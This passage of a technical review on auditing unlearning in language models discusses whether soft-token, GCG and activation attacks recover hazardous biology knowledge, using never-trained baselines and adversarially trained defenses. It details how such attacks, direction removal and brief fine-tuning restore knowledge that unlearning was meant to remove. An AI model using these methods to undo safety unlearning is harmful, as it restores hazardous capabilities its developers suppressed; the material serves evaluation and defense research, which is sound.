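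Chen and colleagues don't separate these cases. They cite Schwinn and colleagues' work as an example of the attacks they are testing, and the first version of their paper concludes that such attacks misrepresent how well unlearning methods work. They are more careful in the abstract of the published version, where they write that soft-token attacks "can be an inadequate tool" for auditing and can elicit any information "in a strong auditor setting". The last qualification matters because the auditor's main strength in their experiments is already knowing the answer.

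## Controls that separate recovered knowledge from supplied knowledge

In Chen and colleagues' attack on a Llama 2 model never trained on TOFU, the soft tokens supplied the answers. This is a counterexample to Łucki and colleagues' argument that an attack that does not change the weights can only reach knowledge the weights have preserved. An evaluator therefore needs to know what an attack would score on a model without the knowledge it is meant to recover. Several controls help estimate that score, though each can mislead.

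### The same attack on a never-trained model

The most direct control is to repeat the attack on a never-trained model and compare the scores. The evaluator should rerun the search instead of reusing the finished input, since an input optimized on one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The budgets must also match in steps, input length, training questions and restarts. If the evaluator keeps the best of 24 prefixes for the unlearned model but runs only one search on the never-trained model, luck alone could produce a gap in scores.

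A never-trained model has nothing to recall. Its score under attack can come only from the input, from clues in the test, or from general abilities such as ruling out absurd options. Let $O$, $U$ and $N$ be the accuracies of the original, unlearned and never-trained models, all under the same attack. Then

$$R=\frac{U-N}{O-N}$$

is a rough estimate of the share of the knowledge that the attack recovered. Comparing the unlearned model only with its own score before the attack would count everything the attack supplied as recovered.

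The control fails if the attack is too strong. If soft tokens can force any answer out of any model, $O$ and $N$ are both close to 100% and $R$ is meaningless. The control can also fail if the attack works badly only on the unlearned model. RMU can spoil the gradients that a token search relies on, while a never-trained model's gradients are intact, so the search may do better on the never-trained model even though it contains less of the knowledge. In that case, a low $U$ doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed.

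The other obstacle is compute, because outside TOFU a model never trained on the target data usually has to be trained from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15,600 GPU-hours for each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards.

### Drawing facts from a random network

This problem arose before anyone attacked unlearned models. To measure what language models know, researchers optimized prompts to draw facts out of BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, and took its score as a lower bound on the number of facts it stored. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether some of those facts might have come from optimizing the prompts rather than from BERT.

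The test covered 41 relations, such as place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts for each. For each relation, the researchers optimized a few soft tokens on 800 other facts of the same kind, with BERT's weights frozen. Because the training and test facts did not overlap, the prompt seemingly could not carry answers from one set to the other. The fact that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should not help predict where John Donne was born.

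But the training facts did help. A rule that always gave the most common training answer, without using a language model, scored 17.3% on the test. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that also learned which words in a name go with which answers, scored 24.6%. It got 62% of manufacturers right, largely because names like "Chevrolet Impala" include the manufacturer.

To see whether optimized prompts could exploit such patterns too, Zhong and colleagues ran the same search on a network with BERT's architecture and random weights. Such a network is hard to optimize, so they added a second control that kept BERT's trained layers and randomized only the input embeddings. The searches found prompts that produced a fair number of correct answers, even though random weights cannot store facts. A prompt can do this by pushing the output towards a common answer whatever the subject, such as "French",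 which is right for 60% of the native-language questions.

The scores by type of relation suggest where the optimized prompts got their advantage:

| Relation | Naive Bayes, no language model | BERT, hand-written prompt | BERT, optimized soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to one, such as "capital of" | 0.3% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| Many to one, such as place of birth | 28.6% | 32.4% | 54.1% |
| Many to many, such as "shares a border with" | 21.8% | 24.7% | 40.1% |
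| All | 24.6% | 31.1% | 48.6% |

Optimization raised the score only for relations whose answers could be guessed from the training facts. For capitals, which can't be guessed this way, BERT must have known the answers, and the optimized prompt did worse than the hand-written one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the one-to-one group contains only two relations, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that good prompts for them are rare and hard to find.

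Zhong and colleagues divided the test into easy facts, which the random controls could predict, and hard ones. Their soft tokens beat earlier methods on both groups, so the tokens seem to improve guessing as well as the recovery of facts that BERT had stored. Subtracting 24.6% from 48.6% would not give the share of facts that BERT knows, because BERT may also know many of the facts that a classifier can guess.

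An evaluator of unlearning could do the same by removing every question that a never-trained model answers correctly under attack, then scoring the unlearned model on the rest. The comparison needs a second, independent run on the never-trained model, because its first-run score on the remaining questions is zero by construction.

A network with random weights is a lenient baseline, however, because it can't process language. A model that had lost only its hazardous biology knowledge could still use a hint in the question or rule out an implausible option.

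### Shortcuts in questions the attack has not seen

Testing on held-out questions rules out the simplest kind of supplied knowledge, a prefix that contains the answers to its training questions. But a prefix could still supply a general rule that works across the whole test, and the WMDP biology test has at least one such rule. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy. Three large open models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the four options without the question. Some of that accuracy may come from real knowledge, since someone who knows biology can reject a false statement without seeing the question.

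The enhanced GCG prefix raised the RMU model's score from 29.9% to 53.9%. A prefix that only made the model favor long options could in principle raise it to 46%, which is two thirds of that gain. Six training questions might be enough for a search to find such a prefix.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly when shown only the answer options. Scoring the published prefix on the remaining 868 would be an easy check, but an imperfect one, because a question that one of the three models missed may still contain a clue.

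### Models that never read about the topic

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to providing a model never trained on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the strongly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The weakly filtered model differed from the strongly filtered one only in the final stage, where they used a classifier to restore some of the flagged documents.

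They also protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which, much like RMU, trains a model to redirect its activations on hazardous text. A second version added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations. In unlearning terms, the unfiltered model is the original, the circuit-breaking models are unlearned, and the filtered models are never-trained.

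The fill-in questions don't show the four possible answers. The evaluator takes the one with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer. The research group EleutherAI published the models on its *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, which lists the following scores, measured without any attack. Guessing would score 25% on both tests.

| Model | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Fill-in, 1,076 questions |
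|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Strongly filtered | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weakly filtered | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% |

The filtered models are at chance on the fill-in questions but about ten points above chance on multiple choice, even with the easiest questions removed, so the answer options must be raising their scores. On the full WMDP biology test, the filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2%, well above the RMU model's 29.9%. Zephyr-7B is a different model, but if a version of it that had never learned hazardous biology also scored about 40%, the first ten points of any gain under attack would only bring the RMU model up to that baseline.

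O'Brien and colleagues then used an attack related to the embedding attack, which adds vectors to the activations on the prompt's tokens at five depths in the network and leaves the weights unchanged. They fitted these universal vectors to 32 held-out questions with 64 steps of gradient descent, and ran each attack three times.

The paper describes the attack as "surprisingly effective" against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it did not succeed on fill-in questions. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to general heuristics that the models picked up for multiple-choice questions. A leak in the filter is a less likely explanation, because knowledge that had slipped through should have helped with the fill-in questions too.

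They also fine-tuned the unfiltered and a filtered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents from the training data for MMLU, after removing anything on the blocked topics. Both models gained only about two points on the 868 questions. Practice with the format therefore helps little, and the attack probably relied on something more specific to WMDP, such as how its right and wrong options are worded.

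A filtered model's score under attack thus provides the baseline that the WMDP attacks on unlearned models have lacked. It includes whatever the attack can get from clues, format and general biology, so only the amount by which an unlearned model's score exceeds it is evidence of recall. But the baseline is specific to one model, one attack and one test, so it can't simply be subtracted from the enhanced GCG results on Zephyr.

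The circuit-breaking models also show how a comparison with a model never trained on the topic can miss stored knowledge. Under the same attack, the version with latent adversarial training scored lower than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, even though its weights still held the knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, which have little to do with bioweapons, its protection soon failed, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The attacked model scored higher than the filtered ones on the fill-in questions, so those questions gave a better indication of what it knew.

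The 2026 conference version of *Deep Ignorance* also describes a universal GCG attack on the same models. The attack optimized a 20-token prefix on 32 questions with their answers, for 20 steps of 256 candidates each. On average, the filtered models resisted it better than the circuit-breaking models did, as one would expect if only the circuit-breaking models had knowledge to recall. But the attack used 5,120 candidates in total, about 2% of what Zou and colleagues used in their main experiments, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would hold up against a longer search.

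Fill-in questions are still easier than open generation, because the right answer is always one of the four candidates. Asking the model to write its own answer removes that help, but a model may retain a fact it cannot express, as with RMU models that choose the right letter and then write gibberish. The *Deep Ignorance* models have no chat training and, according to EleutherAI, often fall into repetition, so a test of written answers would partly measure fluency. Using both formats helps because a correct written answer is strong evidence of knowledge if the input did not contain the answer, while a correct letter followed by nonsense is inconclusive.

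### When no never-trained model exists

Few models have a counterpart trained without the data to be forgotten, but an evaluator can still run some controls on the unlearned model itself. One control is to repeat the attack with false answers, such as "Hogsbridge", as targets, to check whether it can force any answer, true or false. The false answers have to be as plausible as the true ones, and for many questions only a model never trained on that data could confirm that they are.

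For a universal prefix on a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can train the prefix with wrong letters as targets and measure accuracy on new questions. If accuracy fell to 10%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, the model would need some way of recognizing the right answers to avoid them so consistently. This control also fails if the options give the answer away. For instance, always choosing the shortest option might score below 25% on WMDP without any knowledge of biology.

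Optimizing toward a target that omits the answer, such as an opening phrase, keeps the search from copying the answer into the input. The model may still guess correctly over many attempts, or the phrase alone may elicit the answer, so the evaluator should also test the same phrase with unoptimized tokens.

### Evidence from outside the prompt

For RMU, the best support for reading enhanced GCG's gains as recall comes from experiments without an adversarial input. Łucki and colleagues tried several on the same public RMU model, and on their NPO and DPO models. These are the WMDP biology scores, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr-7B:

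| Method of recovery | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Enhanced GCG | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

To remove directions, they ran the original and the unlearned model on questions about the forget set and averaged the difference between their activations in each layer. They then deleted that component from the unlearned model's activations whenever it ran:

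$$\mathbf{d}_l=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h^{(l)}_{\text{unl}}(x)-h^{(l)}_{\text{orig}}(x)\right],\qquad h^{(l)}\leftarrow h^{(l)}-\frac{h^{(l)}\cdot\mathbf{d}_l}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_l\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{d}_l.$$

In two dimensions, with $\mathbf{d}=(1,0)$, this turns an activation of $(5,2)$ into $(0,2)$. The step erases one component and keeps the rest.

The procedure averages over many questions to get one direction, applies it to every question, and never adjusts it to make an answer more likely, so it would be very hard to supply 440 extra correct answers this way. Better use of clues is not a convincing explanation either. The RMU model's score on MMLU, which has the same multiple-choice format, barely changed, from 57.1% to 57.3%. Its 64.7% is also ten points above the best options-only score among O'Brien and colleagues' three models.

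Fine-tuning could teach a model new facts, so Łucki and colleagues used samples from the retain set. Ten such samples can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions on hazardous biology. In comparison, fine-tuning on unrelated text did not improve the filtered models' scores, and even 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the topic were less effective against them than against the circuit-breaking models. The RMU model, however, reached 62.4% after training on five samples from the forget set. Since a model seldom learns a subject from five examples, this training may only have undone a distortion.

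So the RMU model's weights almost certainly still held most of the knowledge, and its later layers could use it once the distortion was gone. Enhanced GCG targets the same distortion, so the simplest explanation for much of the 24-point gain is that the prefix weakened it. Some of the gain may still come from choosing long options.

Łucki and colleagues could estimate how much knowledge the prefix recovers by comparing the models' mistakes. If the prefix restores recall, the RMU model should often choose the same wrong option as the original model. A prefix that supplied correct answers would not be expected to reproduce those errors, and one that favored long options would cause different errors.

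The evidence for NPO is less clear. Removing directions brought that model only to 45.1% and lowered its MMLU score by 6.5 points, so the method also damaged unrelated abilities. Ten retain-set samples brought it to 52.7%. Łucki and colleagues report that all three models recovered completely with 1,000 samples.

In every column of the table, some change to the weights or activations recovered more than the prefix did. Testing a model only with attacks on its input can therefore greatly underestimate what it has kept. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) recommends attacks that alter a model's internals for assessing risks before release, and found that these attacks easily undo even defenses designed to resist them. O'Brien and colleagues report that its fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

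Tests that change a model's weights are more sensitive to leftover knowledge than input attacks are, but longer training on the topic can put the knowledge back. They therefore need the same control as input attacks, a comparison model that had not been trained on the topic before the test. They are also weak evidence of what a customer who can only type prompts could recover.

### A worked example

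Suppose an evaluator tests an original model, an unlearned model and a never-trained model, each on 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. For each model, the evaluator optimizes a universal prefix on 20 other questions, with the same budget. The invented scores below show accuracy without and with the prefix.

| Original | Unlearned | Never-trained | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 → 66% | 30 → 58% | 38 → 42% | The unlearned model kept much of the knowledge |
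| 65 → 70% | 30 → 52% | 38 → 52% | The gain is no evidence that it kept any |
| 65 → 99% | 30 → 98% | 38 → 98% | The attack supplies answers, and the test can't measure storage |
| 65 → 66% | 30 → 31% | 38 → 42% | The attack failed, and the knowledge may or may not remain |
| 65 → 66% | 37 → 41% | 38 → 42% | The scores are what successful removal would produce |

When the unlearned model reaches 58%, comparison with its earlier score suggests that the attack recovered 28 of the 35 lost points, or 80%. The formula with the never-trained model gives $(58-42)/(66-42)$, or 67%. The lower figure is the better estimate because the prefix raised the never-trained model's score by four points without any recall.

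If the unlearned and never-trained models both reach 52%, the formula gives zero, but without the control, the unlearned model's 22-point gain would look like a successful attack. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two such scores is uncertain by about four points in either direction, so the unlearned model could have kept up to a quarter of the knowledge without the test detecting it.

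An unlearned model that scores 30% before the attack and only 31% after it should make the evaluator suspicious if a model that never learned the subject scores 38%. Forgetting alone would not push the score below 38%, so the unlearning has probably damaged the model or trained it to avoid right answers. A sensible next step would be to fine-tune both models on the same unrelated text. A jump in only the unlearned model's score would reveal suppressed knowledge.

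The scores of 37% and 41% are the best result an unlearning method could achieve in this test, but they show only that this prefix search found no difference between the two models. The same fine-tuning comparison would be worth running here.

Asking for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones can also change the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator retests the two models that tied at 52%, using the same prefixes but removing the options. If the unlearned model gets 120 of the 1,000 questions right and the never-trained model gets 15, the unlearned model did keep some of the knowledge. The multiple-choice scores hid this because both prefixes exploited clues in the options.

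## Unlearning methods built to resist optimized inputs

Ordinary unlearning trains on plain questions, so its loss never penalizes a model for answering when an optimized prefix is added. Developers can instead run an attack during training and teach the model to withhold the answer anyway. Some models trained this way leak less under attack, but their developers have often tested them with weak attacks or attacks not designed to break the defense.

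### Attacking the model while training it

The training sets two optimizations against each other. Let $\delta$ be a perturbation added to the model's embeddings or hidden activations on a question $x$, and let $\kappa$ be its maximum length. The objective on the forget set is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\kappa}\ -\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\right].$$

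The inner step keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for the perturbation that makes the forgotten answer $y$ most likely. The outer step then changes the weights to make the answer unlikely even with that perturbation. The two steps alternate, and a second loss on the retain set protects the model's other abilities.

Suppose a single activation $h=1$ determines the score of an answer, and the answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Ordinary unlearning might produce the score $4h-7$, which is −3 and gives a probability of 5%. A perturbation of 1 raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%. Adversarial training might instead produce $0.5h-3.5$. The score without an attack is still −3, but the same perturbation raises the probability only to 8%. An attacker who can use a perturbation of 8 can still raise it to 73%, so the protection depends on $\kappa$.

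The inner step could search for ordinary tokens with GCG, but this takes a lot of computation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the computation needed to train Llama 2's chat model to refuse harmful requests. Compared with refusal training alone, training against GCG suffixes took 6,558 times as many passes through the model, and training against perturbed embeddings and activations took 9 times as many.

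Perturbing the question's activations takes less compute than optimizing a real prompt, but it is only a substitute for one. It can produce activations that no text would, and it can miss some that a long prefix would produce. It also doesn't add tokens that the model can attend to directly while writing the answer, as a prefix does.

### Latent adversarial unlearning

Yuan and colleagues developed their defense, latent adversarial unlearning, after their suffix attack recovered answers from models unlearned with NPO. They argue that any adversarial prompt has to change the model's activations, so they perturb the activations directly. On each batch, they optimize a perturbation at the fourth layer for six steps, then update the weights with the perturbation in place. AdvGA and AdvNPO are the resulting versions of gradient ascent and NPO.

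They tested these on facts about famous people, scoring replies with ROUGE-L. People designed some of the forget-set questions to get around unlearning. The neighbor questions cover related facts that the model should keep. For example, a model that has to forget J.K. Rowling should still know who Harry Potter's best friends are.

| Model | Forget set | Neighbor questions | General factual knowledge |
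|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 76.9 | 87.6 | 53.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 49.6 |
| AdvGA | 57.2 | 74.0 | 49.4 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 56.7 |
| AdvNPO | 15.5 | 63.3 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 66.2 | 72.0 | 61.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 52.4 | 41.4 | 48.7 |
| AdvGA | 30.2 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| NPO | 38.3 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| AdvNPO | 18.7 | 58.6 | 61.4 |

On Llama 3, AdvNPO lowered the forget-set score by 25 points compared with NPO. It also lowered the score on neighbor questions by 12 points, but did not reduce general factual knowledge. AdvGA was much less selective on Llama 3.1, where the neighbor and general scores fell almost as far as the forget-set score. The drop in general scores contradicts the paper's claim that the methods have almost no effect on general capabilities.

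On the MUSE benchmark, in a test where Llama 2 had to forget news articles, AdvNPO lowered the knowledge score on the forget set from 63.9 to 6.1. But the score for knowledge the model should have kept also fell, from 55.2 to 7.3. Plain NPO had already caused most of this damage, so the low forget-set score is weak evidence of resistance.

To test whether AdvNPO's adversarial training resists optimized suffixes, Yuan and colleagues attacked ten defended models on the test questions themselves. The attack still raised their scores, but models without the defense gained nearly twice as much. If the undefended models gained about 15 points, as in the earlier NPO experiment, the defended ones gained roughly 8.

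Suffixes optimized on the original model had little effect on the defended models, although against plain NPO they had worked almost as well as direct attacks. This is weak evidence against gradient masking, which would tend to hurt a direct attack more than one that uses another model's gradients. But the suffixes may also have failed because the defended models had become too different from the original.

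Perturbations in early layers worked best, but perturbing the embeddings gave no benefit. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because perturbing the embeddings alters the whole question, whereas a suffix leaves the question's own tokens in place. They did not attack AdvNPO with soft tokens, so its resistance to embedding attacks is unknown.

A small random perturbation improved forgetting even with no inner optimization steps, so some of the benefit may come from training on perturbed activations in general rather than from finding the most damaging perturbation. Too many inner steps made forgetting worse.

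### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues apply the same idea to several existing methods. Their inner step is "targeted", meaning it pushes the model towards a particular unwanted output, whereas an untargeted attack would only push it away from the desired output. They usually perturb four layers spread through the network, but for RMU they found that perturbing the activations just before the layer RMU steers worked best.

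For Harry Potter, they modified Eldan and Russinovich's method to also train the model away from the original text, and then added the inner attack. Llama 2's chat model scored 0.46 to 0.71 on their measure of familiarity with the books, depending on the prompt. The inner attack lowered familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the books, and from 0.038 to 0.012 with Spanish prompts. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, compared with 46.7% for the original model.

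Adding the attack to a form of gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology from 37.4% to 26.9%, close to chance. Adding it to RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy from 28.4% to 24.4%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points.

These scores do not involve optimized inputs, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not run GCG or an embedding attack on the unlearned models. They used GCG only in their refusal experiments, where it succeeded against the original Llama 3 chat model on 19.7% of requests. Refusal training lowered this to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent perturbations lowered it to 0.9%. The result is encouraging for refusals, but a model trained to refuse can keep all its knowledge.

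A test that changed the weights showed that the unlearned models, too, had kept much of their knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues repeatedly trained each model on just two texts from the forget set, for up to 20 steps. This raised the biology accuracy of the model unlearned with gradient ascent to 63.0%, about the same as the original model's 62.5%. When latent adversarial training had been added, accuracy still rose from 26.9% to 55.4%, recovering 80% of what was lost. Two texts can't teach a model most of what a biology test covers, so most of the knowledge was still there, though the defense had made it somewhat harder to restore.

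### Random noise on harmless text

Dang and colleagues apply random noise, instead of an attack, to the retain set. They are mainly concerned with an ordinary user whose harmless question contains a word from the forget set. To imitate this, they replaced a wrong option in each MMLU question with the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 47.3%, although the correct option was still there.

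Random noise augmentation adds a random vector $\delta$ to the original model's activations on retain-set text. The unlearned model then learns to match the noisy activations or the outputs they produce. This raised accuracy on the altered questions to 52.3% for the RMU model and from 24.9% to 56.0% for one DPO model.

It is not obvious why the noise helps RMU. If the noise averages to zero and each of the $d$ entries in $\delta$ has variance $\nu$, the expected retain loss at one token is

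$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left\lVert M_{\text{unl}}-(M_{\text{orig}}+\delta)\right\rVert_2^2=\left\lVert M_{\text{unl}}-M_{\text{orig}}\right\rVert_2^2+d\nu.$$

The added term does not depend on the weights, so on average the noise leaves the objective unchanged. Any benefit for RMU must come from the randomness of individual training steps. With NPO and DPO, the noise passes through later layers before it reaches the retain loss, which can change the average target.

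Dang and colleagues also prove a guarantee under simplifying assumptions, giving the probability that the noise cancels the damage a forget-set word does to a harmless answer. That probability stays below one half no matter how much noise the developer adds, and the guarantee does not cover attackers who optimize the input.

They nevertheless ran enhanced GCG for 1,500 steps on models with and without the noise. Using biology data, they obtained the WMDP biology scores below. The labels in brackets give the measure, squared error or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, used to keep outputs on the retain set close to the original model's. The last two columns show accuracy after removing activation directions, an attack that needs no adversarial input. The original model scored 64.5%.

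| Unlearning method | Enhanced GCG, no noise | Enhanced GCG, with noise | Directions removed, no noise | Directions removed, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 → 30.9% | 30.5 → 42.8% | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| RMU, adaptive vector size | 29.4 → 43.9% | 31.3 → 34.6% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| RMU, random shift from original activations | 27.8 → 37.0% | 31.3 → 37.6% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
| NPO (KL) | 28.8 → 32.2% | 29.6 → 49.7% | 62.4% | 61.7% |
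| NPO (squared error) | 27.0 → 52.9% | 30.6 → 32.4% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| DPO (KL) | 29.1 → 43.4% | 29.4 → 36.1% | 59.7% | 59.6% |
| DPO (squared error) | 28.0 → 33.5% | 33.3 → 49.6% | 55.1% | 51.7% |
| SimNPO (KL) | 26.5 → 29.7% | 29.6 → 39.2% | 62.2% | 62.5% |

With noise, the score under enhanced GCG was higher for five methods and lower for three. The changes range from a 20-point drop to a 17-point rise, and they look more like luck in individual searches than an effect of the noise. Dang and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't consistently help or harm resistance to knowledge recovery. The noise also made the models relearn forgotten material faster.

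The SimNPO model without noise shows that a low score can be misleading, because the token search failed to reach knowledge that was still in the weights. Enhanced GCG raised the model's accuracy only to 29.7%, but removing directions raised it to 62.2%. General damage can't explain the low result, since the model scored 55.9% on MMLU, compared with 58.4% for the original.

### Imitating a novice

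Erasure of language memory (ELM) has no attack in its training loop, but its developers present it as robust. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the original model to estimate how a novice would continue a text. They compute its next-token probabilities after a preface that describes a novice, $c_+$, and after one that describes an expert, $c_-$. The unlearned model learns the distribution

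$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{orig}}(v\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{orig}}(v\mid c_+,x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(v\mid c_-,x)}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $v$ is a possible next token and $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose the original model continues "Harry's best friend is" with "Ron" 60% of the time and "Tom" 40%. With the expert preface the split is 80 to 20, and with the novice preface it is 40 to 60. For $\eta=1$, the products are $0.6\times0.5=0.3$ for "Ron" and $0.4\times3=1.2$ for "Tom", so the target gives "Ron" only 20%.

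ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7% and its MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 56.6%. Its replies on hazardous topics were much more fluent than RMU's. On a four-option Harry Potter test, ELM lowered the Llama 2 chat model's score from 66.4% to 38.3%, while Eldan and Russinovich's method lowered it only to 58.6%.

The evidence that ELM resists GCG consists of one example. Gandikota and colleagues optimized a suffix for up to 5,000 steps to make the model start its response with a target phrase. The original model began to answer the prompt, but the ELM model wrote about a Japanese band. The paper reports no accuracy under this attack, and the prompt in the printed example differs from the one described in the text.

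*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* got a different result with a stronger search, enhanced GCG, which raised the score of an ELM version of Zephyr from 26.6% to 49.3%. Linear probes had also scored close to chance at every layer, which suggested that ELM had removed the knowledge. But the probes read activations from questions without a prefix, so they can't detect knowledge that the model uses only when a prefix changes those activations.

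Newer methods don't always aim to resist optimized inputs. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for the layers that store facts, push their activations on forget-set text away from the original values, and filter out updates that would disturb retained knowledge. They report a loss of general ability of 1.7% on WMDP and 3.1% on MUSE, but these figures don't measure what an attack could recover. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replace RMU's random vector with a direction that represents a concept such as truthfulness, and state that they don't aim to improve robustness.

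### Judging a claim of resistance

An attack should be adapted to the defense it tests, as enhanced GCG is to RMU. ELM mainly changes early layers, so an adapted attack could try to make the unlearned model's activations just after the last changed layer match the original model's. Against a model trained to resist perturbations in layer 4, an attacker could try longer prefixes, soft tokens or perturbations in other layers.

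The attacker's budget should also exceed the one used in training. AdvNPO trains the model to withstand perturbations found in six steps and limited to length $\kappa$, so resisting another such perturbation shows only that the training did what it was designed to do. An evaluator should keep increasing the budget until the attack's success rate stops rising.

| Defense | Optimized input used against the unlearned model | Was it adapted? | What the evidence supports |
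|---|---|---|---|
| AdvNPO | Suffixes optimized on the original or the defended model | Partly, through the defended model's gradients | A smaller leak, with no proof of removal |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | None in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests | Not applicable | Much of the knowledge returns after brief training |
| Random noise augmentation | Enhanced GCG, 1,500 steps | It was designed for RMU and related methods | No consistent benefit, and low scores often reflect a failed search |
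| ELM | GCG on one prompt, later enhanced GCG | Not at first | The first test was too weak |

A model can score low even under a large, well-fitted attack because of masked gradients or general damage, so the evaluator still has to check for both. For example, when Gandikota and colleagues left out ELM's retain loss, biology accuracy fell to 24.3%, the lowest score in their comparison, but general damage also reduced MMLU accuracy to 23.6%.

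### Why the goal needs a limit

No one should claim that a defense can withstand every soft prompt, because Chen and colleagues showed that soft tokens can force a given answer even out of a never-trained model. If an attacker who knows the answer and has unlimited soft tokens still can't make a model write it, the optimizer is probably failing or the model has lost the ability to write ordinary text.

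A more sensible goal is that, for a given amount of effort, the unlearned model should be no easier to attack than a never-trained one. Let $S_B(M)$ be the highest success rate that any attack within budget $B$ reaches on model $M$. The goal is then

$$S_B(M_{\text{unl}})\le S_B(M_{\text{never}})+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Nobody can try every attack, so a real test gives only a lower bound on each side. A developer could still falsify a claim of resistance by finding one attack that works clearly better on the unlearned model and holds up when repeated.

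For perturbations of activations, the developer must also choose $\kappa$. One approach is to raise it until the perturbations can force false answers, such as "Hogsbridge" for the village near Hogwarts. Suppose a perturbation of length 2 forces 4% of false answers and one of length 10 forces 95%. At length 10, forcing true answers would be almost no evidence that the model retained the knowledge, so a useful test would use a length nearer to 2. The developer should also measure how far real prefixes move the activations. If a 100-token prefix usually moves them by 6, training with $\kappa=2$ would leave the model vulnerable to ordinary text.

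The min-max objective keeps rewarding a lower probability for the forgotten answer, even after the answer has become less likely than it would be for a model that had never seen it. A developer could instead train the model to match a reference distribution while the perturbation is applied. One such reference is the distribution ELM uses to imitate a novice, although it is only the original model's estimate of what a novice would write.
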